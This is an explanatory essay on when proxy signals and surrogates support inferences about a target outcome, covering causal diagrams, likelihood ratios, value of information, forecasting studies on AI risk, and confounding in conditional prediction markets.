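# When proxy signals mislead about the outcome an AI system is asked to estimate

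## What an inference from a proxy to a target needs

A proxy is something people measure because they cannot, or cannot yet, measure the thing they care about. Doctors use cholesterol levels to judge whether a drug will prevent deaths, and education officials use test scores to judge whether smaller classes will help pupils in their later working lives. Statisticians have studied for decades when such inferences hold. AI systems now face the same problem because people ask them to estimate outcomes years away from the data available today.

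Suppose a city runs a job-training programme and asks an AI agent (a language model that can search for information and run analyses with little supervision) whether the programme will raise participants' earnings in five years. The agent has only employment figures from three months after the training. It finds that 70% of participants have jobs and reports that the programme will probably raise earnings. That may be right, but the conclusion depends on several other things that the 70% figure doesn't establish.

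The *target outcome* is what the user asked about, which can be an event, a quantity or the effect of an action. Here it is the programme's effect on earnings after five years. A *proxy signal* is anything that stands in for the target outcome in the analysis, here the employment figures. A *proxy event* is a proxy signal that either happens or does not, such as "more than half of participants have a job at three months". When someone uses a proxy signal to judge what an action does to the target outcome, the proxy signal serves as a *surrogate*. That term comes from medicine, and other fields have their own. Technology companies use the term "proxy metric", which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a short-run metric that may be informative about long-run effects. In that paper, the short run can be as little as seven days.

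An *estimand* is the exact quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate, including the population, the time span and the comparison. The city's question leaves all three unclear. The population could be everyone who enrols or everyone who is eligible, and the earnings could be those in the fifth year alone or the total over all five. The programme could be compared with no help at all or with the ordinary job centre that people would otherwise have used. One reasonable estimand is the average difference, in the fifth year after enrolment, between what this year's participants earn and what the same people would have earned with only the job centre. Changing any part of this estimand can change the answer, and if it is left unstated, an agent can easily substitute a quantity it already has.

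The city would rather look at five-year earnings, but it has to set next year's budget now. People most often use a proxy because the target can't be measured in time. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) quotes a discussion among digital technology companies whose top concern was that most experiments run for two weeks or less, while the companies want to know about long-term effects. Sometimes the target is rare. Most patients in a trial may survive the short run, so researchers look at tumour size instead of counting deaths. Following people for years is also expensive, and many drop out. Some targets are too vague to measure at all. If the city had asked whether the programme gives people better lives, any number the agent produced would have been a proxy.

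Over the last two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration approved about 60% of new drugs and biologics on the basis of surrogates, according to *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, a 2026 paper by Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues for ISPOR, a society for health-economics research. The paper adds that most of these surrogates lacked high-level evidence of validation.

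### Forecasting, learning and acting

The same records can seem enough to answer three different questions. Let X stand for "a participant has a job at three months" and Y for "that participant earns more than $30,000 in the fifth year".

**What will happen?** This is P(Y), the probability of Y. The city might use it to predict tax revenue. If conditions stay similar, the city can estimate it reasonably well from the records of past participants, without knowing why they earn what they earn.

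**What will happen if we learn that X occurred?** The answer is P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X. For example, a caseworker hears that a participant has found a job and revises her estimate of how that person will be doing in five years. If people who find work early tend to be more motivated, that helps the prediction, because the job is then a sign of motivation, which will still matter in five years.

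**What will happen if we bring X about?** The answer is P(Y | do(X)). Suppose the city now tells its caseworkers to get every participant into some job within three months. People who would not have found work on their own now have jobs, so having a job is no longer a sign of motivation. Whatever part of the old association came from motivation will not improve their outcomes.

The city's own question is about the effect of an action, the programme, which may change whether someone gets an early job. To estimate the programme's effect on earnings from employment figures, the agent has to know how the programme affects early employment and how an early job affects the later earnings of someone who has it *because of* the programme.

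Learning that a proxy has changed and acting to change it can have very different implications for the target. Autor and Houseman (2010) measured this difference in Detroit's welfare-to-work programme, a setting close to the city's. The programme assigned clients to contractors in rotation, so it was effectively chance which contractor a client got, and some contractors placed far more clients with temporary-help agencies than others did. The data cover about 37,000 spells in the programme that began between 1999 and 2003. Over seven quarters of follow-up, clients who got a temp job earned $407 more per quarter than comparable clients who got no job, so a caseworker who learns of a temp placement should raise her earnings forecast. But the rotation also made it possible to estimate the effect of placements that the contractor caused, and for temp jobs that was a loss of about $235 per quarter.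 The loss is only weakly significant, though the estimates rule out a gain of more than $5. For jobs directly with an employer, the two estimates were similar, with a gain of $514 per quarter in the plain comparison and $493 when the contractor caused the placement.

The $235 loss applies to marginal clients, those whose placement depended on which contractor they drew, while the $407 is an average over everyone who got a temp job. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing different people, and not from the skill and motivation of those who find temp work by themselves, as Autor and Houseman also point out. Still, a city deciding whether to place more people through temp agencies needs to know the effect on marginal clients. A three-month employment rate doesn't distinguish a temp job from a direct hire.

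### Diagrams, potential outcomes and the do-operator

A *causal diagram* shows each variable as a point and draws an arrow from one to another where the first directly affects the second. The simplest diagram for the city is:

programme → job at three months → earnings in year five

In this diagram the early job is a *mediator*, a variable through which the programme affects earnings. A fuller diagram would include motivation, with one arrow to the early job and another to later earnings. Motivation is a common cause of the two, or *confounder*, so early jobs and later earnings would be correlated even if the jobs had no effect on earnings. There may also be an arrow straight from the programme to earnings, for skills that raise earnings only after some years and hardly help anyone find work in the first three months. Bujkiewicz and colleagues give a medical diagram with the same parts. Age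 is a confounder, and statins reduce deaths from cardiovascular disease both by changing lipid levels and by other routes, such as reducing inflammation, so a change in lipid levels may not capture a statin's full effect.

*Potential outcomes* are a second way to state the problem. Each participant has two possible fifth-year earnings: Y(1) with the programme and Y(0) without it. (Y is now an amount in dollars.) The programme's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and nobody can ever observe both. What researchers can hope to estimate is an average. The estimand that Athey and colleagues use is, in slightly simplified notation,

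τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | experiment],

where E stands for the average and the condition restricts it to the population from which the experiment draws its participants.

Early employment also has two versions, X(1) with the programme and X(0) without it. If the figures cover participants only, the 70% is the average of X(1), and the agent has no data on X(0). Perhaps 70% of these people would have found work anyway, in which case the programme did not even change the proxy. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a place, would provide an estimate of the average X(0) within three months, from the people without a place. Everyone's fifth-year earnings would still be unknown until the fifth year.

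The do in P(Y | do(X)) is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. It distinguishes forcing X to a value from simply observing it there, as *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) puts it. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains that, in the diagram, do(X) means deleting every arrow that points into X and keeping the rest. If the city guarantees every participant a job at three months, the arrow from motivation to early jobs disappears, but the arrow from motivation to later earnings stays. P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) differ when X and Y share a common cause that the analysis has not controlled for. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) uses the textbook example of a barometer. A low reading is a good reason to expect rain, but setting the needle to low doesn't make it rain, because air pressure drives both the reading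 and the rain.

More data of the same sort will not distinguish the two explanations, because different causal models can generate exactly the same distribution of observed data. The city's employment and earnings records could be identical whether early jobs build careers or add nothing, with motivated people both finding work quickly and earning more later. To decide between these explanations, an analyst needs outside knowledge of how the labour market works, or a source of variation like Detroit's rotation.

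### Four conditions

The agent's conclusion about the programme needs all of the following:

1. **The proxy must be informative.** Three-month employment has to differ depending on how earnings turn out later.
2. **The association must be of the kind the question needs.** For a forecast, any stable association will do. For a decision, the part that comes from common causes has to go.
3. **Effects on the proxy must carry over to the target.** If the programme raises early employment, that increase has to lead to higher earnings, and the programme must not have large effects on earnings by other routes.
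4. **The relation must still hold in the new setting.** What was true of earlier participants, or of another city, has to be true of these participants here.

Forecasting and learning need an informative proxy and a relation that still holds. Acting also needs the other two conditions. Athey and colleagues state formal counterparts of the last three. *Unconfoundedness* requires that, among people with the same background characteristics, who gets the treatment is independent of their potential outcomes. *Surrogacy* requires that, once the surrogates and those characteristics are known, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome. *Comparability* requires that people with the same surrogates and characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in the experimental dataset and in a second dataset that links surrogates to outcomes. They don't need to assume that the surrogates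 are informative, because the second dataset contains both surrogates and outcomes and shows how closely they are related. But surrogacy can't be tested with the data if one dataset lacks the outcome and the other lacks the treatment.

Early employment may not be very informative about whether job training works. In *What Works?*, Card, Kluve and Weber (2015) summarised over 200 studies of programmes that help people into work. The average impact was close to zero in the short run and became more positive two to three years after completion, with larger gains for programmes that build skills. A disappointing employment figure at three months is therefore weak evidence against a training programme.

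A treatment's effect on a proxy can be a poor guide to its effect on the target. Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, at first lowers earnings and employment, because participants are in training when they could be working. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, took data from the programme's randomised trial, hid the fourth-year earnings in one part of the sample and predicted them from employment and earnings in years two and three. The standard method estimated a gain of $7.05 a week, compared with $15.30 in the trial itself. The standard errors are wide ($3.70 and $5.49), so the true shortfall could be a good deal smaller. Hung and Chen attribute it to a common cause. Able people earn more both early and late, so the method treats low early earnings as a sign of low later earnings, although trainees earn less early on partly because they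 are training to earn more later. Here the estimate from the proxy had the right sign, but that isn't guaranteed. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

A proxy can mislead even when it is the same measure as the target, taken at an earlier date. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) covers GAIN, a job-assistance experiment in California in the 1980s with nine years of data. Using the average effect on employment over the first eight years as the long-term estimate gives a figure outside the confidence interval for the actual long-term effect.

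But an inference from early figures can succeed, even across places. Athey and colleagues also used GAIN. They set aside Riverside's long-term results, used data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predict later employment, and applied that relation to Riverside's experiment. With six quarters of early data, their estimate came close to the nine-year effect. This is a favourable test of the fourth condition, since all four sites were in one state and ran the same programme in the same years. The city's agent would have to borrow a relation from a different programme, and probably from a different decade, and a proxy that used to work can stop working when conditions change. Bujkiewicz and colleagues ask for thorough justification before evidence on a surrogate is applied to a new population or treatment. For the city, that would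 mean finding programmes like its own that have followed their participants for five years.

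## How much a proxy event says about a scenario

Suppose a city's largest employer is a car plant, and the city's analysts estimate a 5% chance that it will close within ten years. Within a year, the carmaker will decide where to build its next model, and the analysts want to know in advance how much that decision should change their estimate. The closure is the scenario they care about, T, and losing the model is a proxy event, E. They guess that the plant has a 60% chance of losing the model if it is heading for closure and a 10% chance if it isn't.

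### The likelihood ratio

How strongly E supports T depends on the *likelihood ratio*, P(E | T) / P(E | not T). Here it is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of T by this ratio. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, which become 6 to 19, or 24%. If the plant gets the model, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.9, about 0.44, and the chance of closure falls from 5% to 2.3%.

Out of 1,000 plants like this one, 50 would close, and 30 of those would lose the new model. Of the 950 that stay open, 95 would lose it too. So 125 plants would lose the model, and only 30 of them would close. Closure is still unlikely after a plant loses the model because it was so unlikely to begin with.

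A proxy event can be nearly certain when the target outcome occurs and still be weak evidence for it. If 95% of plants that close go through a cost-cutting review first, but so do 80% of plants that stay open, the likelihood ratio is 1.19, and news of a review raises the chance of closure from 5% to only 5.9%. An analyst who reports only that almost every closed plant had a review leaves out the rate among plants that stay open, which is needed to calculate the ratio.

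The bottom half of the ratio, P(E | not T), is often harder to estimate because it requires cases of plants that stayed open, and people who study closures collect cases of plants that closed. "Not T" also covers many different futures (strong demand, a new owner, a government rescue), and the analysts need an average over all of them. Past frequencies help only if the industry still works as it did. The ratio applies only to learning that E happened, so the city can't use it to judge whether paying the carmaker to build the new model there would save the plant.

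### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the plant's main supplier also lays off half its staff, and that this event has a likelihood ratio of 6 too. If the two events are independent, both among plants that close and among plants that don't, the ratios multiply. The odds become 36 to 19, and the chance of closure is about 65%. If instead the supplier lays people off exactly when the plant loses the model, the layoffs add no new information and the chance stays at 24%.

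Most real cases are somewhere in between. The analysts need the second event's likelihood ratio *given the first*, P(E₂ | T, E₁) / P(E₂ | not T, E₁). If layoffs follow a lost model 80% of the time at plants that will close and 40% of the time at the others, that ratio is 2. The combined ratio is 12, and the chance of closure is 39%.

An AI system that breaks a forecast into parts can easily make this mistake, because its subquestions may be variations on one question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs AI agents to make their subquestions "diverse and orthogonal". This is sensible advice, but questions that look quite different can still depend on the same fact, so a forecaster has to estimate how much they overlap.

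### Value of information

The analysts may also have to choose which events to watch before they know which will happen. A big change in belief is of little use if the event that would cause it almost never occurs. The *value of information* (VOI) of an event is the change in belief that a forecaster should expect from learning whether it happened, averaged over both answers. (In decision theory the term usually means the expected improvement in a decision, which would be zero here if the city were going to do the same thing either way.)

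McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a report for the Forecasting Research Institute, measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. In this section's notation,

VOI = P(E) · D(P(T | E) ‖ P(T)) + P(not E) · D(P(T | not E) ‖ P(T)),

where D(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

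For the lost model, with logarithms to base 2, D is 0.298 if the event happens and 0.014 if it doesn't. The event has a 12.5% chance, so VOI = 0.125 × 0.298 + 0.875 × 0.014, or about 0.049 bits. (One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.) The maximum VOI would come from learning whether the plant will close, which would remove all the uncertainty in a 5% chance, or 0.286 bits. The VOI of the carmaker's decision is 17% of that maximum. McCaslin and colleagues mainly report this percentage, which can be read as the share of the uncertainty about the target that the answer is expected to remove.

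The table compares the lost model with the cost-cutting review and with a third event, the carmaker's bankruptcy this year. Bankruptcy would raise the chance of closure to 90% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening.

| Proxy event | Chance of the event | Closure if it happens | Closure if it doesn't | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant loses the next model | 12.5% | 24% | 2.3% | 17% |
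| Cost-cutting review | 81% | 5.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Carmaker goes bankrupt | 0.1% | 90% | 4.9% | 1.2% |

Bankruptcy has by far the largest effect but the lowest score. An unlikely event can still score well if the target is also very unlikely. One forecaster in the *Conditional Trees* study put the probability of human extinction from AI at 0.1% and the probability of a certain kind of AI incident at 0.5%. If the incident happened, this forecaster's probability of extinction would rise to 10%. The formula gives only 0.0029 bits, far less than for the car plant, but this is 25% of the maximum, which is only 0.0114 bits. The percentage is high because half of the forecaster's total probability of extinction (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%) lies in futures where the incident occurs.

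A related mistake is to choose events only because their outcome is uncertain. The prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* also calls for subquestions with "high entropy", meaning that the answer shouldn't be almost certain. That rules out some useless questions, but a coin toss has as much entropy as a yes-or-no question can have, and its result doesn't help forecast what happens to car plants. The same prompt does call for subquestions that should improve the final forecast, which is what VOI measures.

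### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to find near-term events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. From May 2022 to October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Each of the 24 gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would change it a lot, preferably events with at least a 10% chance. In most interviews, the interviewees did this for a series of dates, which produced a "conditional tree" in which later events branch from earlier ones.

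The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. They later gave more careful forecasts on 13 of them and on ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

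Even the best questions removed little of the uncertainty. The top one was whether AI systems would kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts would then find that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

The highest-scoring question for 2030 was about AI systems shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs. It averaged 3.55% across eight forecasters, mostly because of the one with the 25% score above. The other seven averaged about 0.5%, and three of them wouldn't have changed their estimate at all. Without that one answer, the interview questions for 2030 would still be roughly six times as informative as the platform ones. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the researchers had picked many of the interview questions for high scores in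 an earlier round, partly with the same superforecasters, and had picked the platform questions for popularity. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platforms don't usually try to maximise VOI.

A larger problem is that the scores measure how people *expect* to change their minds. Nobody yet knows whether they will, or whether doing so would make them more accurate. Many of the forecasters at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability, such as rating "the event happens and AI causes extinction" more likely than "AI causes extinction". Their estimates of the target also moved for other reasons. The average was 0.25% in July 2023 and 0.94% among the seven who answered a further survey in 2024. The difference came mostly from two people who had raised their estimates about fourfold.

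That further survey shows how much double counting can inflate an estimate. It asked forecasters for the probability of extinction under every combination of four high-scoring events. Individually, the events had multiplied the forecasters' estimates by average factors of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Multiplying those together gives a factor of about 1,400, which would raise a probability of 0.25% to an impossible 350%. When the forecasters considered all four events at once, their combined estimate rose by a factor of 10.7. Some of the gap arises because a few extreme answers inflate the separate averages, but the events also overlap.

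People can even disagree about the direction of an update. One question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both generally capable and aligned (reliably doing what people intend). This was the experts' most informative question. A "yes" raised their estimate of extinction risk by half on average, but it lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took "no aligned system" as a sign that there would be no such powerful AI.

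Warning shots raise a similar difficulty, because an AI disaster could be evidence that AI is dangerous, or it could frighten governments into acting. A reader raised this with the Forecasting Research Institute after the study came out, because the experts' estimates of extinction went up after the incident with bank accounts and elections. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in another of their projects, a similar group said a series of deadlier incidents would lower their estimate. "A warning shot" is therefore too vague to have a likelihood ratio.

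Later work has started to measure actual changes in belief. In *CruxBench* (2026), AI models write intermediate questions about a long-run outcome, and the benchmark uses probabilities from a forecasting platform before and after each question resolves. This avoids asking people to predict their own reactions, but only one of the two possible reactions is observed, and other news can move a forecast at the same time. The method still measures beliefs, and a question's resolution could move everyone's forecast in the wrong direction.

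Models may be quite good at writing such questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a session at a 2023 forecasting conference where people judged questions without knowing who had written them. On average, they found questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a weak model by today's standards, more informative than those from the human participants. The test was very small, and the judges' own forecasts were again the only measure of quality.

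### Short-term proxies for long-term forecasts

Forecasters normally improve because questions resolve, which lets organisers pay people for accuracy, find out who is good, and give everyone feedback. A question about the 2070s won't resolve in time for this to be useful. In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk for the Global Priorities Institute, Tereick proposes recovering most of these benefits by asking about an earlier, related event. His example of a long-term question is whether AI will have superhuman abilities on a broad range of cognitive tasks in fifty years. His proxy is whether an AI will, within five years, win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students.

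Tereick judges a proxy by its *sensitivity*, P(E | T), and its *specificity*, P(not E | not T). The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). The lost car model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, so its ratio is 6. A perfect proxy would have 100% for both, but a useless question can easily have 100% for one. If the proxy were "will AI have those superhuman abilities within *five* years?", a "yes" would settle the long-term question, so its specificity would be 100%. But the answer would almost certainly be "no" whatever happens later, so its sensitivity would be close to zero. Choosing a proxy usually means giving up some sensitivity to get more specificity, or the reverse.

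He would have experts write the questions and forecasters supply the probabilities. An expert on AI might think of a technical milestone that a forecaster has never heard of, but the forecaster might still be better at estimating its probability. Given P(E), P(T | E) and P(T | not E), one can calculate everything else, including the VOI, and so pay the expert for a good question straight away.

The forecasters' conditional probabilities then need to be honest and careful, but nobody can score P(T | E) until T resolves. Tereick suggests adapting a "truth serum", a payment scheme that compares people's answers with one another. Each forecaster gives P(E) and P(T | E), and is paid for the accuracy of P(E) as usual. The organisers then pick two other forecasters at random and check whose P(E) is closer to the first forecaster's. If that person's P(T | E) isn't also the closer of the two, the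 first forecaster pays a penalty. The scheme assumes that people who know similar things about the near future should also agree about what it implies for the far future.

This works only under certain assumptions, mainly that people's private knowledge reflects deep facts (such as physical limits on computing) that shape both events more than it reflects chance events along the way. Even then, the scheme checks whether forecasters agree, so forecasters who all share the same mistaken theory would pass. Tereick presents the proposal as a collection of ideas, not finished research. He had also conjectured that rewarding questions for reducing disagreement would be equivalent to rewarding them for VOI, but found that it isn't.

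So far, the short-term results of a 2022 forecasting tournament don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast risks to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so picking out the more accurate forecasters wouldn't settle the disagreement about those risks. Short-term accuracy may still be useful for long-term forecasting, but nobody knows yet which long-term estimates were right. The groups of forecasters also had very similar accuracy, which makes it hard to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

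AI systems reached gold-medal level at the IMO in July 2025. In the same tournament, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. This was Tereick's example of a proxy, and it surprised most forecasters. We can't work out from that alone how much to update about superhuman AI, because the size of the update depends on the likelihood ratio.

Years earlier, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% probability to an AI winning IMO gold by 2025. He said a gold might raise his estimate for transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. His opponent, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had put the probability of a gold at 16% or more. On those numbers, a gold medal is also two-to-one evidence that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster, while no medal would have been only about 1.1-to-one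 evidence for Christiano. One commenter thought two to one was far too strong and suggested about 1.05. Christiano agreed that people shouldn't simply adopt his figure, partly because the bet compared a few hours of thinking on each side and was an imperfect test of their broader views about AI.

### When the question resolves but the scenario doesn't

Forecasters need an exact rule for deciding whether an event has happened, but it can differ from the event people had in mind. Yudkowsky first gave his 16% for the IMO Grand Challenge, whose rules required the AI to be open source before the first day of the olympiad. When he noticed this, he complained that the requirement could lead to a "no" even if the technical ability existed, and he restated his prediction in terms of ability alone.

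The rule could also have produced a "yes" too easily. Christiano was mainly confident that AI would struggle with the *hardest* olympiad problems, but a contestant can sometimes win gold without solving those. One commenter, a former IMO silver medallist, pointed out that five of the six problems in 2015 were of kinds that a specialised program might handle. Such a program could have scored 35 out of 42 without being able to solve the sixth. Christiano's alternative, "solves the hardest problem", needed a mechanical rule for picking that problem, and other commenters found cases where this selection rule would pick one that is easy for a computer.

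The conditional trees study has similar mismatches. One expert proposed "AI systems helping to develop AI systems", or using AI tools to expand their own abilities, as a sign to look for by 2026. The finished question resolves "yes" if any two of three things happen. Two of them are that AI alone has written at least three review articles in reasonably well-cited journals, and that AI alone has written at least three apps in commercial use. Both could happen, and the question resolve "yes", without any AI helping to build another. And if an AI did much of the work of developing its successor alongside human engineers, that work would not count toward a "yes".

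The question about people losing access to their money can resolve "yes" if AI systems keep 1% of a country's population from a significant part of their assets for a year. According to the question's background note, UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime, a little over one account per hundred people. If AI made such decisions and the freezes lasted long enough, ordinary fraud prevention could come close to meeting a rule meant to detect people losing control of their lives.

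Errors in the rule change the likelihood ratio, and missed cases affect it differently from false positives. Suppose the analysts use the rule "the carmaker announces by 31 December that it will build the next model elsewhere". It misses 20% of the cases in which the plant really loses the model, perhaps because the announcement comes in January. It also gives a false "yes" in 5% of the cases in which the plant keeps the model, perhaps because the carmaker later changes its mind. If these errors are equally common whether or not the plant will close, a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.125 = 4 instead of 6, and raises the chance of closure to 17% instead of 24%. If the rule missed cases but gave no false positives, a "yes" would still have a ratio of 6, and only a "no" would be less informative. Even a 5% false positive rate weakens a "yes" this much because the plant keeps the model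 far more often than it loses it.

McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers list likely false positives and false negatives before settling on a wording. The writers could join conditions with "and", which makes false positives rarer but misses more cases, or with "or", which does the opposite. They also wanted to avoid questions whose answer was nearly certain, so they sometimes changed a threshold or dropped a condition. A change that makes a question more likely to resolve "yes" can also take it further from what the expert meant.

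## Common causes, and the difference between observing and acting

A proxy event can have a high likelihood ratio and still not help in deciding what to do. If a carmaker moves new models away from plants with outdated equipment, and later closes those plants because of the equipment, paying it to build a new model at one of them probably won't save the plant. The same problem arises when a surrogate or a company's short-run metric shares a cause with the long-run outcome.

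### A pause on AI training

*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a 2026 blog post by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives a clear example. Its author imagined being a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a legislative pause on training the most capable AI models, and asked the language model Claude Opus 5 how likely an AI disaster was with and without a pause. A disaster meant an event with AI as its primary cause and more than $1 billion in damages. Opus 5 put the probability at 62% if the US adopted a pause before the end of 2026, and at 8% if it didn't.

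Opus 5 gave the pause only a 1.5% chance because the executive and Congress both opposed such measures. According to its explanation, they would change course within weeks only after an enormous shock, which would also make large damages likely. A policymaker could easily conclude from the forecast, wrongly, that a pause would itself make a disaster about eight times as likely. FutureSearch considers the forecast well reasoned and the question at fault.

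We can easily build a model that gives these numbers even though the pause has no effect. Suppose there is a 3.3% chance of a shock. A pause follows 30% of the time after a shock and 0.5% of the time otherwise. Whether or not there is a pause, a disaster happens 90% of the time after a shock and 6% of the time otherwise.

Out of 100,000 such futures, 3,300 have a shock, and 990 of those have a pause. Of the 96,700 without a shock, 484 have a pause. In total, 1,474 futures (1.5%) have a pause, and a disaster happens in 920 of them (62%), compared with 8% of the futures without a pause.

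The effect of *imposing* a pause is a different calculation. Congress's decision can't change whether a shock has happened, so the shock keeps its original 3.3% probability:

P(disaster | do(pause)) = 0.90 × 0.033 + 0.06 × 0.967 ≈ 8.8%.

The probability of disaster without a pause, P(disaster | do(no pause)), is also 8.8%. The conditional forecast uses the same disaster rates, 90% and 6%, but weights the shock at 67% because two thirds of the futures with a pause also have a shock.

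News of a pause would be valuable to an insurer because its likelihood ratio is about 17, far higher than that of the lost car model. But the same association is irrelevant to a legislator choosing how to vote.

Opus 5's numbers are also compatible with a model in which the pause makes a disaster *less* likely. The table compares that model with the first one.

| | Pause does nothing | Pause helps |
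|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shock | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Chance of a pause after a shock / otherwise | 30% / 0.5% | 40% / 0.2% |
| Disaster after a shock, without / with a pause | 90% / 90% | 95% / 70% |
| Disaster otherwise, without / with a pause | 6% / 6% | 6% / 4% |
| **P(pause)** | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| **P(disaster \| pause)** | 62% | 62% |
| **P(disaster \| no pause)** | 8% | 8% |
| P(disaster \| do(no pause)) | 8.8% | 8.9% |
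| P(disaster \| do(pause)) | 8.8% | 6.2% |

In the second model, a pause would cut the risk by almost a third, but a policymaker who relied on the conditional forecasts would oppose it. Other inputs would give the same three forecasts in a case where a pause would be harmful. So the forecasts alone don't even show whether a pause would help or hurt.

The question also doesn't match the policymaker's decision, which is whether to *back* a pause, not whether it becomes law. If the pause has a 1.5% chance of passing, one person's support might change very little, whatever the pause would do if it became law.

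### The dispute over conditional prediction markets

Forecasters knew about this problem long before they could ask a language model such questions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. In a conditional prediction market, the exchange refunds every trade unless a stated condition is met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using these markets to govern, a system he calls *futarchy*. Voters would decide what they want, traders would bet on how well each policy would achieve it, and the government would adopt the policy with the best price.

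*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post by Anders_H, argues that futarchy could get decisions wrong even if traders knew everything there was to know. In its example, Americans want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a nuclear attack by North Korea more likely. There are seven equally likely states of the world. In four of them, Kim Jong-un stays in power. Clinton wins in two of these and Bush in the other two, and each candidate's election is followed by an attack in one state. In the remaining three states, a rebellion overthrows Kim and there is no attack. Bush wins in two of these and Clinton in one.

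Clinton therefore wins in three states and Bush in four, with an attack in one state under each. Market prices would imply a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush. But by assumption, changing the winner would never change whether there is an attack, so the risk is 2/7 whichever candidate voters impose. Bush looks safer in the market only because his victories are more common in the states where Kim has fallen.

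A commenter objected that the difference in risk between the candidates disappears if people know before the election whether Kim has fallen. The risk is 1/2 under either candidate if Kim is still in power, and zero if he has fallen. Anders_H replied that the problem affects anyone who trades before an event that could influence both the decision and the outcome.

Anders_H considered two remedies. One is to run separate markets for every combination of confounders and average them, as in the calculation for the training pause. With ten yes-or-no confounders and two candidates, that would take 2,048 markets, and people would have to agree on what the confounders are. The other, which he thought would definitely work, is for the electorate to commit to following the market, so that nothing except the price can affect the choice.

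A conditional market can give misleading prices even when it makes the decision. The blogger Dynomight, who compared conditional markets to observational studies in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), later came up with an example. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A day before trading ends, the organiser reveals which kind B is. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other one.

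Someone might buy a contract on B before the reveal. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip B and the contract will pay $1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A and the buyer will get a refund. The buyer can therefore reasonably pay nearly $1 for the contract, although B has only a 59% chance of landing heads. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts that a Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran the market and that B went up to 90%.

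Suppose there is a probability α that the organiser flips the wrong coin after the reveal. The fair price of B is then the chance of heads *given that the organiser flips B*:

U = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

With no errors this is $1. With a 14% error rate it is 90 cents, about the price the real market reached. At 50% it is 59 cents, the correct value for someone deciding whether to flip B, because the choice of coin no longer depends on B's type. B's type is the common cause, since it affects both whether the organiser flips B and how B lands.

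By the time the Manifold market closed, everyone knew B's type and the prices were right. Dynomight accepted this and proposed different rules. Every day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes immediately, if it is 2, the organiser reveals B's type, and otherwise nothing happens. Half the time, the market closes before anyone knows B's type.

Out of 1,000 runs, the reveal comes before the market closes in 500, and the organiser flips B in the 295 of those where it always lands heads. In the other 500, the market closes early. If B has the higher price at that point, the organiser flips it in all 500 and gets 295 heads. That makes 590 heads in 795 flips, so the fair price of B before a reveal is 74 cents. This is higher than the price of A, so when the market closes early, the organiser flips a 59% coin although a 60% coin was available. This lowers the chance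 of heads by only one percentage point. But if A had a 70% chance of heads, B's price would still be 74 cents, and flipping B would lower the chance of heads by 11 points.

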